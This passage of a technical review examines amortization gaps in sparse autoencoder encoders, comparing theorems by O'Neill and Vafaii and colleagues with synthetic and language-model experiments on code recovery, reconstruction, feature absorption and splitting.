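The published statement allows negative sources and requires the encoder to output their absolute values. A ReLU encoder without biases cannot do this even when d = M, because a latent with a positive output for z has a zero output for −z. For ReLU encoders, the rank argument is therefore needed only if each source has a fixed sign. The statement's condition k log(M/k) ≤ d also omits a constant from compressed-sensing theory. The condition holds in the paper's illustrated case of three sources, two dimensions and k = 2, but signed codes are not unique there because any two atoms span the plane. The restricted isometry property guarantees unique codes if it holds for vectors with up to 2k nonzero entries.

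The contradiction requires only d < M and k ≥ 2. Compressed sensing is used only for comparison. The restricted isometry property ensures that some other method can recover the codes, so the failure comes from the encoder rather than the problem itself. The distribution of the sources only determines which codes can occur. The proof contains no prior density, likelihood, posterior or ELBO, so the theorem is about code-recovery error and takes only its name from VAE theory. By the inequality in the previous section, the theorem implies a positive excess squared error when the encoder's wrong code also has at most k active latents, but a wrong code with more active latents could still reconstruct x perfectly.

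### Earlier results on recovery

Earlier theorems seem to contradict this one. *Sparse coding and autoencoders* (Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2017) proves that, on noiseless data from a nonnegative sparse code, the encoder of a ReLU autoencoder with tied weights finds the code's support (the set of active latents) with high probability. The proof requires each weight vector to be close to its true atom, the atoms to be nearly at right angles, and the smallest active value to be not too small relative to the largest.

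The proof relies mainly on the bias, which keeps inactive latents at zero. If δ is the largest distance between a weight vector and its atom, and μ the largest cosine between two atoms, then each active source changes another latent's pre-activation by at most (δ + μ) times the source's value. With k active sources of average value m, the total interference on an inactive latent is at most km(δ + μ) on average. Rangamani and colleagues subtract twice this amount from every pre-activation. An inactive latent then stays at zero unless the interference is far above average, and the conditions on the atoms and values keep the active latents positive.

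If active values lie between a and b, the probability that a given inactive latent fires is at most exp(−2km²/(b − a)²). This bound is strong only when many sources are active. In the simulations, values ranged from 1 to 10 and no more than about two sources were active at once, so the bound is about 0.2. With 20 active sources, it would be about 3 in 10 million.

Nguyen, Wong and Hegde proved similar results with Gaussian noise in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (2018). The conference version is *On the Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Autoencoders* (2019). For nonnegative codes, either a ReLU with a suitable negative bias or a hard threshold at half the smallest active value finds the support. For signed codes, they use the hard threshold, which also recovers the signs.

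Both papers also studied how the dictionary is learned. Rangamani and colleagues showed that the expected gradient of the reconstruction loss is close to zero around the true dictionary when the number of latents is large. Their simulations suggest that the true dictionary is a minimum, but the gradient result does not prove it. Nguyen and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to a small neighbourhood of the true dictionary if it starts close enough and has unlimited data.

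O'Neill and colleagues reconcile these theorems with their own in an appendix. The earlier guarantees apply only when the weights are already near the true dictionary, and they hold with high probability for random codes, whereas the new theorem requires exact recovery of every possible code.

This is correct, but a more important difference is that the earlier theorems concern recovery of the support, while the new one requires the correct values as well. Whenever G₁₂ is not zero, a ReLU encoder gives latent 1 the wrong value for almost every code in which sources 1 and 2 are both active, so its failures are not limited to rare or adversarial codes. In the three-atom example, the output (0.5, 0.5, 0) has the right support but the wrong values. Both kinds of theorem can therefore hold for the same encoder on the same input. Once the support is known, a least-squares fit to the active atoms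 gives the exact values if there is no noise.

Support recovery is not guaranteed at the sizes people use either. For a ReLU encoder, Nguyen and colleagues require that no two atoms have a cosine above δ/k, where k is the number of active latents. Any 16,000 unit vectors in 768 dimensions, the width of the language model GPT-2 Small, include a pair whose cosine is at least 0.035 in absolute value. Even with δ as large as 0.15, the condition would allow only four active latents. Nguyen and colleagues call a related limit on k restrictive and possibly a weakness of their analysis.

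A sufficient condition can be stricter than necessary, so a rough calculation for typical codes is more informative. Suppose the 16,000 atoms point in random directions in 768 dimensions, 36 of them are active with value 1, and the encoder uses the true atoms as weights. The interference on an inactive latent then has a standard deviation of √(36/768), or 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, about 1 per cent of inactive latents fire, giving nearly 170 false activations compared with 36 true ones. A threshold of 0.9 removes almost all the false activations but misses about a third of the active latents. A trained encoder can use other weights and may do better, but the theorems do not guarantee that it will.

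### A theorem about the posterior

With noise, no method can always recover the true code, and the natural target is the posterior. Vafaii and colleagues' Proposition 4.1 (2026) assumes that the data come from the kind of model that BeFOND fits, with binary latents, a linear decoder and Gaussian noise. Latent j is on with probability πⱼ, strictly between 0 and 1 and independently of the others. Suppose that atom i is neither orthogonal nor parallel to some other atom. Then no weights wᵢ, bias bᵢ and scalar function fᵢ satisfy

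$$f_i(w_i^\top x+b_i)=p(z_i=1\,|\,x)\quad\text{for every }x .$$

The reason is an effect called explaining away. Rain or a sprinkler can make a lawn wet. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely, and the sprinkler becomes less likely even though the lawn looks the same. The wet roof is evidence about the sprinkler only because rain is a competing explanation, so the weight we give the roof should depend on how plausible rain is.

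Vafaii and colleagues give this case numbers. The input x has two coordinates, the wetness of the lawn and of the roof. Rain adds (2, 3), the sprinkler adds (2, 0), each has prior probability 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.05. The proof works with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of being on divided by the probability of being off. If rain is latent 1 and the sprinkler latent 2, the sprinkler's log-odds are

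$$a_2(x)+\log\frac{1+e^{a_1(x)-c}}{1+e^{a_1(x)}},\qquad c=\frac{D_1^\top D_2}{s^2}=3.63 .$$

Here aⱼ(x) is the log-odds that latent j would have if the other were known to be off, and it is a linear function of x. The second term is the correction for rain. It is near zero when rain is very unlikely and approaches −c when rain is certain. The gradient of the whole expression, which gives the effect of a small change in each coordinate, is

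$$\frac{1}{s^2}\Big(D_2-\big[\sigma(a_1)-\sigma(a_1-c)\big]D_1\Big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. The bracket changes with x, so the gradient changes direction. The table holds the lawn's wetness at 2 and varies the roof's.

| Wetness of roof | Probability of sprinkler | Effect of lawn on sprinkler's log-odds, per unit | Effect of roof, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
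| 0 | 0.40 | 1.79 | −0.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.29 | 1.11 | −1.05 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.98 | −1.25 |

A single-projection encoder f(wᵀx) gives the same output for all inputs with the same wᵀx, so w fixes the ratio between the effects of lawn and roof for every input. In the exact posterior, that ratio is near zero when the roof is dry and large and negative when it is wet, so no choice of w and f can match the posterior.

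For larger dictionaries, the proof moves x far away in directions that make most of the latents certain. If all latents other than i become certain, the log-odds gradient of latent i approaches Dᵢ, so w would have to be parallel to Dᵢ. But if x moves far in a direction orthogonal to an atom Dⱼ that overlaps with Dᵢ, latent j can stay uncertain while the rest become certain. Evidence for latent j then still changes the log-odds of latent i. This adds a component along Dⱼ to the gradient, which contradicts the requirement that w be parallel to Dᵢ.

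The exceptions are latents whose atoms are orthogonal or parallel to every other atom. If an atom is orthogonal to the others, none of them can explain the same part of the input. If atoms are parallel, one projection contains all the relevant evidence. Almost every dictionary has no such latents.

### Which encoders the proposition covers

Vafaii and colleagues list ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and BatchTopK SAEs once a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch. They also list Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size. Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, are included if both decisions use the same projection. In all of these SAEs, each latent is a scalar function of one projection.

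TopK is outside this class because whether a latent is active depends on the pre-activations of all the others. This dependence is a crude form of the competition between latents that explaining away requires.

The proposition does not cover TopK, but TopK cannot compute the exact posterior either. When a TopK latent is off, it stays off for slightly different inputs, so its output is zero throughout a region. The exact posterior probability varies within every region, and no function applied to the latent's output can recover that variation. The resulting error can be too small to matter, so it is more useful to measure how far an encoder is from the posterior.

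### The average gap in nats

An appendix by Vafaii and colleagues makes this comparison for single-projection encoders. Let R(q) be the KL divergence from q to the true posterior, averaged over inputs from the model. Both the encoder and its competitor must output a factorized distribution, with a separate probability for each latent. Let q\* be the best such distribution for each input, r\* its vector of probabilities, and r the vector that a single-projection encoder outputs. Then

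$$R(q)-R(q^*)\;\ge\;2\Big(1+\frac{\lambda_{\min}(J)}{4}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\|r-r^*\|_2^2 ,$$

where J contains the overlaps between different atoms, divided by the noise variance, and zeros on its diagonal. The condition is that its smallest eigenvalue λ_min(J) exceeds −4. Vafaii and colleagues also prove that the expected squared distance on the right cannot be made arbitrarily small by choosing a better single-projection encoder. The left side is an amortization gap in the original sense of Cremer and colleagues, and no amount of training can close it.

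They computed the gap for rain and the sprinkler by searching numerically for the best single-projection encoder. The best factorized distribution has an average divergence of 0.0085 nats, which is the approximation gap. It arises because rain and the sprinkler are dependent in the posterior, and separate probabilities cannot express that dependence. The fitted encoder has a divergence of 0.0216 nats, so its amortization gap is 0.0130 nats, or about 60 per cent of the total. The table gives the probabilities for a lawn wetness of 2.

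| Method | Rain, roof at 1.5 | Sprinkler, roof at 1.5 | Rain, roof at 3 | Sprinkler, roof at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.961 | 0.033 |
| Best factorized distribution | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.974 | 0.020 |
| Fitted single-projection encoder | 0.218 | 0.139 | 0.958 | 0.064 |

The encoder's estimate for the sprinkler is too low when the evidence from the roof is neutral and too high when the roof is wet. Its fitted direction for the sprinkler gives the roof a moderate negative weight, a compromise between the ratios that different inputs require.

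The same result shows that repeated updates for each input, like those in the BeFOND model, approach q\* and so eventually beat every single-projection encoder. This is guaranteed only when the condition on J holds, because the condition ensures that there is only one optimum. With stronger overlaps, each competing explanation can have its own local optimum.

The condition is narrow. If all atoms have the same length, it holds whenever that length is below two standard deviations of the noise, and for an overcomplete dictionary it holds only then. Features this weak are hard to detect. Even an isolated feature that is equally likely to be on or off would be misjudged at least 16 per cent of the time. In the rain example the eigenvalue is −3.63, but if the noise standard deviation were 1 instead of 1.05, the eigenvalue would be exactly −4 and the condition would fail. The proof therefore covers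 features that are weak relative to the noise, but many SAE latents of interest may be much stronger.

### How the two results compare

Vafaii and colleagues describe their proposition as a generalization of O'Neill and colleagues' theorem, but neither result implies the other.

| | O'Neill and colleagues | Vafaii and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | At most k active, with varying values | On or off, independent |
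| Noise | None | Gaussian |
| Target | The true code | The posterior probability of each latent |
| Dictionary | More atoms than dimensions | Two overlapping, nonparallel atoms are enough |
| Source of the failure | Rank of the linear map | Explaining away |

The rain and sprinkler example has two atoms in two dimensions, so the rank argument does not apply to it. Without noise, an encoder could invert the dictionary and recover both latents exactly, but it cannot compute their posterior when there is noise. Conversely, the proposition does not apply to whether an encoder gets a latent's strength right, because the latents in the proposition have no strength.

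Both results follow from the encoder's shallow architecture, not from amortization itself. O'Neill and colleagues note that the rank argument does not apply to encoders with several layers or a fixed number of built-in refinement steps. The theorems do not show that training would find good weights for such an encoder.

They also don't establish how large the error is. For two latents, the explaining-away term changes the log-odds by at most the overlap c. If c is 0.1, learning that the other latent is on can lower a probability of 0.5 only to about 0.475, so a single projection would be nearly exact. With many latents, the limit is the sum of the absolute overlaps with all other atoms, which can be large when there are thousands of small overlaps. Whether the error is large on a given input depends on which latents are plausible together, so the dictionary alone does not determine it.

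Neither proof shows that real activations follow its model. If activations were noise-free combinations of k atoms, the right dictionary would allow perfect reconstruction. The SAEs that Mencattini and colleagues trained left much of the variance unexplained, though the learned dictionary may account for some of that. The Bernoulli model allows for a remainder but treats it as Gaussian noise. It also gives each feature a fixed strength and makes features independent, although the features of a text or an image often occur together. Correlated features would change the correction that explaining away requires, and could make a single projection either better or worse than it is in the model.

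## Experiments where the true codes are known

The theorems do not determine the size of the encoder's error, but synthetic data is one way to measure it. A researcher picks a dictionary, draws sparse codes, multiplies the two, and trains an SAE on the products alone. The code-recovery error is the distance between the encoder's codes and the true codes, and the dictionary error is the mismatch between the learned atoms and the true atoms. For a real network's activations, nobody knows the true codes or atoms, so only the excess loss is measurable.

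### Four encoders under three conditions

In their main experiments, O'Neill and colleagues drew codes with exactly 3 of 16 latents active, took the active values from a standard normal distribution, and projected the codes into 8 dimensions without noise. They compared four ways of finding codes:

- a standard SAE encoder;
- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds a hidden layer to the encoder and keeps the linear decoder;
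- sparse coding, which finds each code by gradient steps on the L1 objective and learns its own dictionary;
- inference-time optimization, which keeps a trained SAE's dictionary and optimizes the code for each input.

Their score is the mean absolute correlation between matched pairs of learned and true latents. The same score measures how well the learned dictionary matches the true one when it is applied to atoms instead of codes.

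| Condition | How the encoder trains | Correlation with the true codes |
|---|---|---|
| True codes known | Directly on the true codes, with no dictionary | MLP with 1,024 hidden units about 0.1 above the SAE |
| True dictionary known | On reconstruction error, with the true dictionary fixed | MLPs nearly 10 per cent above the SAE; inference-time optimization highest |
| Neither known | Together with the dictionary | SAE, MLPs and inference-time optimization about equal; sparse coding over 10 per cent higher |

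The known-dictionary condition comes closest to isolating the effect of amortization, because all the methods use the same correct atoms and differ only in how they find the code. However, as the paper writes the objectives, the SAE and the MLPs minimize only reconstruction error, while inference-time optimization adds an L1 penalty. With 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, many wrong codes reconstruct the input perfectly, so some of the advantage of inference-time optimization may come from the penalty. Measuring every method's excess loss on the same objective would have settled this, but the paper reports correlations instead.

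Training on the true codes also removes the dictionary from the problem, so it tests how well an encoder can represent the map from activations to codes, which is the subject of O'Neill and colleagues' theorem. The theorem's rank argument does not apply to an MLP, yet the MLPs reached a correlation of only about 0.6. If the sources take both signs, as the paper describes, part of that shortfall comes from the ReLU output, which cannot represent negative values, rather than from amortization. A latent that equals its source when the source is positive, and is zero otherwise, has a correlation of only 0.73 with it. This limit applies to both the SAE and the MLP, so it does not explain the difference between them.

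O'Neill and colleagues describe that difference as slightly bigger in a larger version with 1,000 latents, 200 dimensions, 20 active latents and 500,000 samples. It also persisted when they made some latents much more frequent and stronger than others, following a Zipf distribution, and the MLPs' correlation rose to about 0.8 in that case.

When neither the codes nor the dictionary is known, a low score can come from the encoder, the atoms or both. The MLPs and sparse coding learned better dictionaries than the SAE, by about 10 per cent. Dictionary scores at this size need care, however, because even an untrained dictionary would score well above zero. A random direction in 8 dimensions typically has a correlation of about 0.7 with the nearest of 16 random atoms. Across other numbers of latents and dimensions, sparse coding beat the SAE in almost every case, while the MLP and the SAE were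 roughly equal.

O'Neill and colleagues also counted floating-point operations. By their formulas, one input takes 528 with the SAE, 1,840 with an MLP of 32 hidden units, 12,816 with 256 hidden units, and about 70,500 with 100 steps of inference-time optimization. With the true dictionary, the two MLPs ended at similar scores, so the smaller one got most of the benefit of a hidden layer with about 3.5 times as many operations as the SAE. They also report that sparse coding needed about as much compute as the 256-unit MLP. That comparison is doubtful because the printed training formula for sparse coding contains terms that grow with the number of samples, while the MLP's formula does not.

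### Replacing the encoder of a trained SAE

Barin-Pacela and colleagues asked how much of an SAE's error would disappear if one kept its dictionary and replaced its encoder. Their data are also noiseless sums of atoms, but the active values are uniform between 0 and 1, so a ReLU can represent them. They withheld certain combinations of latents from training. When the first latent was active in training, the other active latents came from one half of the remaining latents. In the test on new combinations, they came from the other half.

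The comparison has three main steps. The first is the SAE as trained. The second runs FISTA, the iterative L1 solver, on the SAE's frozen dictionary, and the third runs it on the true dictionary. A gain from the first step to the second is due to the encoder, and a gain from the second to the third is due to the dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also ran classical dictionary learning, using FISTA to find the codes.

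With 10 active latents and 5,000 training samples, the SAE encoder and FISTA on the same dictionary both scored roughly 0.15 to 0.4 for most SAE types. Classical dictionary learning scored 0.75 to 0.95 where it worked. Starting FISTA from the SAE's codes did not change its result after convergence, as expected for a convex problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck.

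Their own numbers support this for some SAEs and contradict it for one.

| SAE | Its own encoder | FISTA on its dictionary | FISTA on the true dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU or JumpReLU, 5,000 latents | about 0.25 | about 0.40 | about 0.95 |
| TopK, 100 latents | 0.35–0.45 | about 0.87 | at least 0.95 |

In the first row, a better encoder closes about a fifth of the distance to the best score, and the dictionary accounts for the rest. In the TopK row, the proportions are reversed. The TopK figure of 0.87 was measured on new combinations and the encoder's score on familiar ones. New combinations are harder for SAEs, so a matched comparison would probably show an even larger gain. The learned TopK atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, but only 49 per cent of the latents the encoder activated were truly active. Because the dictionary is nearly right and about half the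 selected latents are wrong, most of the error must come from the encoder. The paper mentions TopK as an exception but leaves its general conclusion unchanged.

Two features of the set-up may have led the SAEs to learn worse dictionaries than they could have. One is the weak sparsity penalty. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs were trained with a penalty weight of 0.0001, a thousandth of the weight in FISTA, and in the smaller settings they activated about 90 per cent of their latents. When a network can use nearly every atom for every input, training does little to push it towards the true ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the weight over three orders of magnitude, but only in FISTA, after the SAE had finished training. TopK, which enforces sparsity during training, was the type that learned good atoms at 100 latents.

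The other is the amount of data. With 5,000 samples, 5,000 latents and 10 active at a time, each latent appears in only about 10 samples. Classical dictionary learning failed at this size too, and its score fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 latents. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also varied the number of samples from 100 to 100,000 with 100 latents. Classical dictionary learning rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 samples, while the ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed between 0.35 and 0.45 throughout and JumpReLU got worse. Nobody ran the same test at the large size, so classical dictionary learning could have failed there simply because it had too few samples.

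### Whether the two studies disagree

The two papers agree on the comparisons they both made. With the true dictionary, optimizing each code beats a trained encoder in O'Neill et al. and recovers the codes almost perfectly in Barin-Pacela et al. With an SAE's learned dictionary, optimizing the codes helps little in either paper, except in the TopK case. Dictionaries learned with per-input codes do better in both papers, given enough data.

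The papers appear to conflict because they use "amortization gap" for different quantities. O'Neill and colleagues mean the error an encoder makes when the dictionary is correct or irrelevant. Barin-Pacela and colleagues sometimes mean the whole difference between an SAE and FISTA with the true dictionary, a comparison that changes both the encoder and the dictionary. Only their frozen-dictionary test separates the effects of these two changes, and it measures code recovery, which does not necessarily improve when the excess loss falls.

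The two versions of the second paper contradict each other about which source of error is larger. In the proceedings abstract, Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that the amortization gap "dominates all other error sources". In the longer version they blame the dictionary, although their appendix also shows consistent improvements from replacing the encoder. Replacing the encoder can help and still leave most of the error in place, as it does for ReLU and JumpReLU at 5,000 latents. The TopK result fits the proceedings abstract and the ReLU result fits the longer version, so which error is larger probably depends on the type of SAE and the size of the problem.

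Even a clean frozen-dictionary test would not measure the total harm from amortization. Vafaii and colleagues point out that the two errors are coupled during training, since the inferred codes determine how the dictionary changes. A poor encoder can therefore produce a poor dictionary. Replacing the encoder afterwards does not repair the dictionary, so the test counts the damage as dictionary error. The better atoms that O'Neill and colleagues obtained with MLP encoders are consistent with this.

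Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a second piece of evidence for it when they continued training the 100-latent TopK dictionary with FISTA codes. The score on new combinations rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds, whereas a random dictionary started at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to reach the same score. Joint training had thus already produced good atoms, and training with FISTA codes improved them further. The switch also replaced the TopK objective with an L1 objective, so better inference does not account for all of the improvement.

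### Comparison with two findings about VAEs

Cremer and colleagues found that larger encoders had smaller amortization gaps in VAEs, but their decoders changed along with the encoders. The synthetic experiments with known codes or a known dictionary avoid this problem, and they support the finding for the step from no hidden layer to one, which improved code recovery by about 0.1 with everything else fixed. With the true dictionary, going from 32 to 256 hidden units made training faster but did not noticeably raise the final score. Scores did rise with width, up to a point, in an ablation by O'Neill and colleagues, but that ablation trained the dictionary along with the encoder.

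The benefit of a larger encoder also depends on whether the test data resembles the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to an SAE in a toy problem with three latents in two dimensions. The training data contained latents 1 and 2 together and latents 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The larger encoder recovered the codes almost perfectly on the combinations it was trained on. It failed completely on the missing combination, assigning every point to one of the training combinations. FISTA doesn't favor the training combinations, because it computes each code from only the dictionary and the input. Zhang and colleagues found similar encoder overfitting in VAEs, but with an easier test, since their held-out images came from the same distribution as the training images.

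There is less evidence for the other VAE finding, that a decoder adapts to the inference method it trains with. O'Neill and colleagues' dictionaries differ depending on the encoder, so the encoder influences the atoms. Adaptation is the stronger claim that training produces a worse dictionary because it suits the encoder. Testing this requires knowing the lowest loss achievable with each learned dictionary, which neither paper reports.

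The synthetic experiments are compatible with adaptation in SAEs but do not test it. An adapted dictionary would leave per-input optimization little to improve, which could explain the frozen-dictionary result. But a dictionary whose atoms point in the wrong directions would give the same result with any inference method, whether or not the dictionary had adapted. The TopK SAE fits adaptation poorly, because FISTA found far better codes with its dictionary than its own encoder did.

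### What the generating model takes for granted

All of these experiments assume the model that an SAE is meant to discover. Activations are exact sums of a few atoms, the number of active latents is fixed, and in most runs the SAE has as many latents as the data has sources. O'Neill and colleagues list constant sparsity and uncorrelated latents among their limitations. In their Zipf experiment, which relaxed the assumption of equal frequencies, scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6 when neither the codes nor the dictionary was known, and the lead of sparse coding shrank. Results from these simplified settings may therefore overstate how much per-input inference would help elsewhere.

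The generating model also defines a posterior over codes, which an ordinary SAE lacks. In these experiments, with 3 active latents in 8 dimensions and atoms in general position, only one sufficiently sparse code fits each input, and without noise that code has posterior probability 1. The VAE's inference gap would then be infinite for any other single code, however close, so a correlation or distance is a more useful measure.

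With a posterior this narrow, there is no need to spread probability over several plausible codes, as a VAE's encoder must. The experiments can show that an SAE encoder misses a code that the data determine uniquely, but not how it would compare with a posterior on noisy activations, where several codes may be plausible. They also aren't evidence that a language model's activations have a true code.

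## Experiments on language-model activations

The true codes for a language model's activations are unknown, so researchers compare encoders by how well they reconstruct the activations and how interpretable their latents are. In these experiments, better inference usually improves reconstruction but does not reliably produce better features.

### What researchers measure without a true code

Excess loss can be measured without knowing the true code, but few studies report it. Sun and colleagues report it as $\ell(\hat z)-\ell(z^*)$, the L1 loss of the encoder's code $\hat z$ minus that of the best code $z^*$.

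Most studies compare reconstructions at equal L0, the average number of active latents per input. They often report normalized mean squared error (NMSE), which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than a constant. Another measure, loss recovered, comes from running the language model with the reconstruction in place of the activation. In a 2024 progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Conmy and Nanda report that using one SAE's reconstructions in GPT-2 XL raised the model's prediction loss from 2.88 to 3.06, whereas replacing the activation with zeros raised it above 10. The SAE therefore recovered about 97.5 per cent of the loss.

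Other measures concern what the latents mean. In automated interpretation, a language model writes an explanation of a latent based on texts that activate it, and a second model uses this explanation to predict where else the latent will be active. Sparse probing tests how well one or a few latents can detect a concept that people have labelled.

Two further scores measure feature absorption and feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (2024), by Chanin et al., describes a latent that seems to detect words beginning with S but stays off for "short". A more specific latent for "short" has absorbed the general feature and supplies that part of the activation instead. In feature splitting, several latents share a concept that one could represent. *Tree SAE* (2026) sets out the usual test for both, which uses the first letters of words because the right answer is always known. A classifier restricted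 to a few latents is used to find the ones that best detect a letter. The absorption rate depends on how often these latents miss the letter, and a concept counts as split if adding another latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.

A high interpretability score is weak evidence that an SAE's encoder infers codes close to the best ones, because an encoder with random weights can also score well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on two language models while keeping either the encoder or the decoder at its random initial weights, and these SAEs stayed competitive on standard measures.

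These measures score either single codes or a latent's activity over many texts. They would not change if many other codes were equally probable, so none of them is a distance to a posterior.

### Better codes from a fixed dictionary

In the same 2024 update, Lewis Smith tested the encoder separately from the dictionary by replacing only the encoder of trained SAEs with inference-time optimization. The algorithm, gradient pursuit, starts with no active latents, so the residual (the part still to explain) is initially the whole activation. Each step adds the latent whose atom has the largest inner product with the residual. It then moves the values of all active latents along the gradient of the squared error, using the step size that reduces the error most, and sets any negative values to zero. After k steps, at most k latents are active, so one dictionary can be tested at any sparsity.

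On a one-layer language model, gradient pursuit recovered clearly more of the loss than the trained encoders at the same L0. Smith saw similar results at other places in the network and in larger models. With a random dictionary of the same size, gradient pursuit did very badly, so the gain depends on the dictionary the SAE had learned.

This is good evidence that the encoders could be improved, but it doesn't measure their excess loss. An encoder trained with an L1 penalty learns to output shrunken values. Gradient pursuit has no such penalty, so it can reconstruct activations better than even an encoder that minimizes its own loss perfectly. SAE encoders also tend to output many small values that raise L0 and contribute little. But gradient pursuit must also have chosen better latents, because it did better than keeping the encoder's strongest latents and re-optimizing their values.

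It is less clear whether the new codes are easier to interpret. Smith inspected a few latents by hand and found no obvious difference. A reader of the update suspected that the extra accuracy came from uninterpretable adjustments at low activation levels. For one latent, at an L0 of about 40, the two methods' values were highly correlated when the latent was strongly active and almost uncorrelated when it was weakly active. The low correlation at weak activations fits the reader's suspicion, but it would also fit an encoder that misses faint features.

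Smith's most surprising result was that a dictionary from an SAE with an L0 of 99 gave the best reconstructions even when gradient pursuit used only about 20 latents. It outperformed dictionaries from SAEs trained to be that sparse. A test that kept only the top k outputs of the original encoder supported the same conclusion. Training an encoder and a dictionary together at one sparsity therefore does not necessarily produce the best dictionary for that sparsity. This resembles the VAE finding that a decoder adapts to the inference method used in training, but a strong sparsity penalty could also damage the dictionary directly, regardless of the encoder.

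Better inference made much less difference in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2025). The study separated the part of an SAE's error that a linear function of the activation can predict from the rest, called nonlinear error. Gradient pursuit reduced the nonlinear error only very slightly. This is compatible with Smith's result if much of Smith's gain came from correcting shrinkage, since an error that scales with the activation is largely linear.

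### Encoders trained with their own dictionaries

O'Neill and colleagues compared three systems on GPT-2 Small. They trained each on the 768-dimensional layer 9 activations from 406 million tokens of web text, and each learned its own dictionary of 16,896 atoms. The first system was a standard ReLU SAE. The second had an MLP encoder with a hidden layer of 8,448 units. The third used a locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which has no learned encoder and finds the codes with 100 gradient steps.

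To score the latents, they drew 500 from each system. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each latent from the ten tokens that activated it most and the output words its atom promotes or suppresses. A second instance of GPT-4o then predicted which new examples would activate the latent.

| Encoder | NMSE | L0 | Dead latents | Median F1 of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.061 | 35.66 | 11% | about 0.6 |
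| MLP | 0.055 | 31.13 | 22% | 0.83 |
| LCA | 0.070 | about 18.56 | none | about 0.6 |

The MLP reconstructed activations better than the SAE while using fewer active latents, and its latents were much easier to explain. This is evidence against the worry that a powerful encoder will find features the language model does not use, which is a common reason for keeping encoders simple. O'Neill and colleagues argue that one linear map may be too weak to read a transformer's activations, because the transformer computes them through many rounds of attention and nonlinear layers. The explainability result is not conclusive, because a latent can be easy to explain without having any role in the model's computation.

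It is also unclear how much of the MLP's advantage comes from better inference. The MLP had its own dictionary, and its encoder had more than eleven times as many weights as the SAE's. Running gradient pursuit on both dictionaries would have separated the effect of inference from that of the dictionary. The LCA result fits poorly with an explanation based on amortization, since LCA is the only system without a shared encoder and its latents scored no better than the SAE's. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to poor tuning, which is plausible. LCA codes were never exactly zero, so its L0 counts only values above 0.00001, and its lack of dead latents means little.

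O'Neill and colleagues report a Kruskal–Wallis statistic of 1,856 for the difference between the systems, but with 1,500 scores the statistic cannot exceed 1,499. Either the test used something other than one score per latent, or the reported number is wrong. The medians are 0.6 and 0.83, a difference large enough that it probably does not depend on the test. However, the scores depend on each latent's strongest activations, which tend to be the easiest to explain.

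David Chanin got nearly the opposite result in the LessWrong post *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (December 2025), where he trained SAEs with a different iterative encoder, matching pursuit. This encoder repeatedly selects the atom with the largest inner product with the residual and subtracts that atom's contribution. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) had introduced matching pursuit SAEs to capture hierarchical features, and Chanin expected these SAEs to reduce absorption.

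Chanin compared matching-pursuit SAEs with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at L0 values of 85 and 265. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents and was trained on 300 million tokens, using activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The matching-pursuit SAEs explained more variance in every comparison, but they had a much higher absorption rate and did worse at sparse probing across more than 140 datasets, both with one latent and with 16. Matryoshka SAEs had the worst reconstruction and the least absorption.

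Chanin suggests that a more expressive encoder is better at absorption, which improves reconstruction at a given L0. The experiment involved only a few training runs, and Chanin does not call the analysis rigorous. Matching pursuit is greedy, so it may not find the best codes. The experiment shows that switching to a more powerful encoder can make an SAE as a whole worse for interpretability, but because training with matching pursuit also changed the dictionary, it does not show how the same encoder would perform with a standard SAE's dictionary.

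Matching pursuit makes training much slower, because each step takes as much computation as a full pass through a standard encoder. Training took about 24 hours with Chanin's limits on the number of steps, compared with about 2 hours for a standard SAE. Without those limits, it could exceed 100 hours.

### Amortization as a cause of absorption and splitting

Sun and colleagues make the strongest claim about amortization. They argue that one shared encoder has to compromise between inputs, and that this compromise produces absorption, splitting, dead latents and dense latents. To test this, they compared the standard encoder with two alternatives that use the same dictionary. The semi-amortized version starts from the encoder's code and improves it for each input with a few steps of

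$$z\leftarrow\max\!\big(z-\alpha\,(D^\top(Dz-x)+\lambda\mathbf 1),\,0\big),$$

where α is the step size. This is ISTA, a simpler relative of FISTA. The non-amortized version solves the whole problem from scratch. Sun and colleagues adjusted λ so that the versions had similar numbers of active latents.

The proposed remedy, LocA-SAE, uses several encoders instead of optimizing each code. It first measures how much the inputs that activate each latent of a trained SAE differ in direction. This angular variance is 1 − ‖μ‖, where μ is the average of those inputs after scaling each to length 1. LocA-SAE then sorts the latents into eight groups by angular variance and gives each group its own encoder and TopK limit, such as 6 active latents in one group and 1 in another. The groups share a decoder, and fine-tuning follows.

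| Model and SAE | Inference | NMSE | Dead latents | Splitting | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, TopK | Encoder only | 1.499 | 0.307 | 0.053 | 0.225 |
| Pythia, TopK | Encoder, then ISTA | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.134 |
| Pythia, LocA-SAE | Grouped encoders | 0.427 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.055 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU | Encoder only | 0.341 | 0.102 | 0.032 | 0.923 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU | Encoder, then ISTA | 0.236 | 0.086 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

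The splitting column gives the rise in F1 when the classifier can use two latents instead of one. Every failure score falls when ISTA refines the codes. The dictionary is the same, so the change must come from inference.

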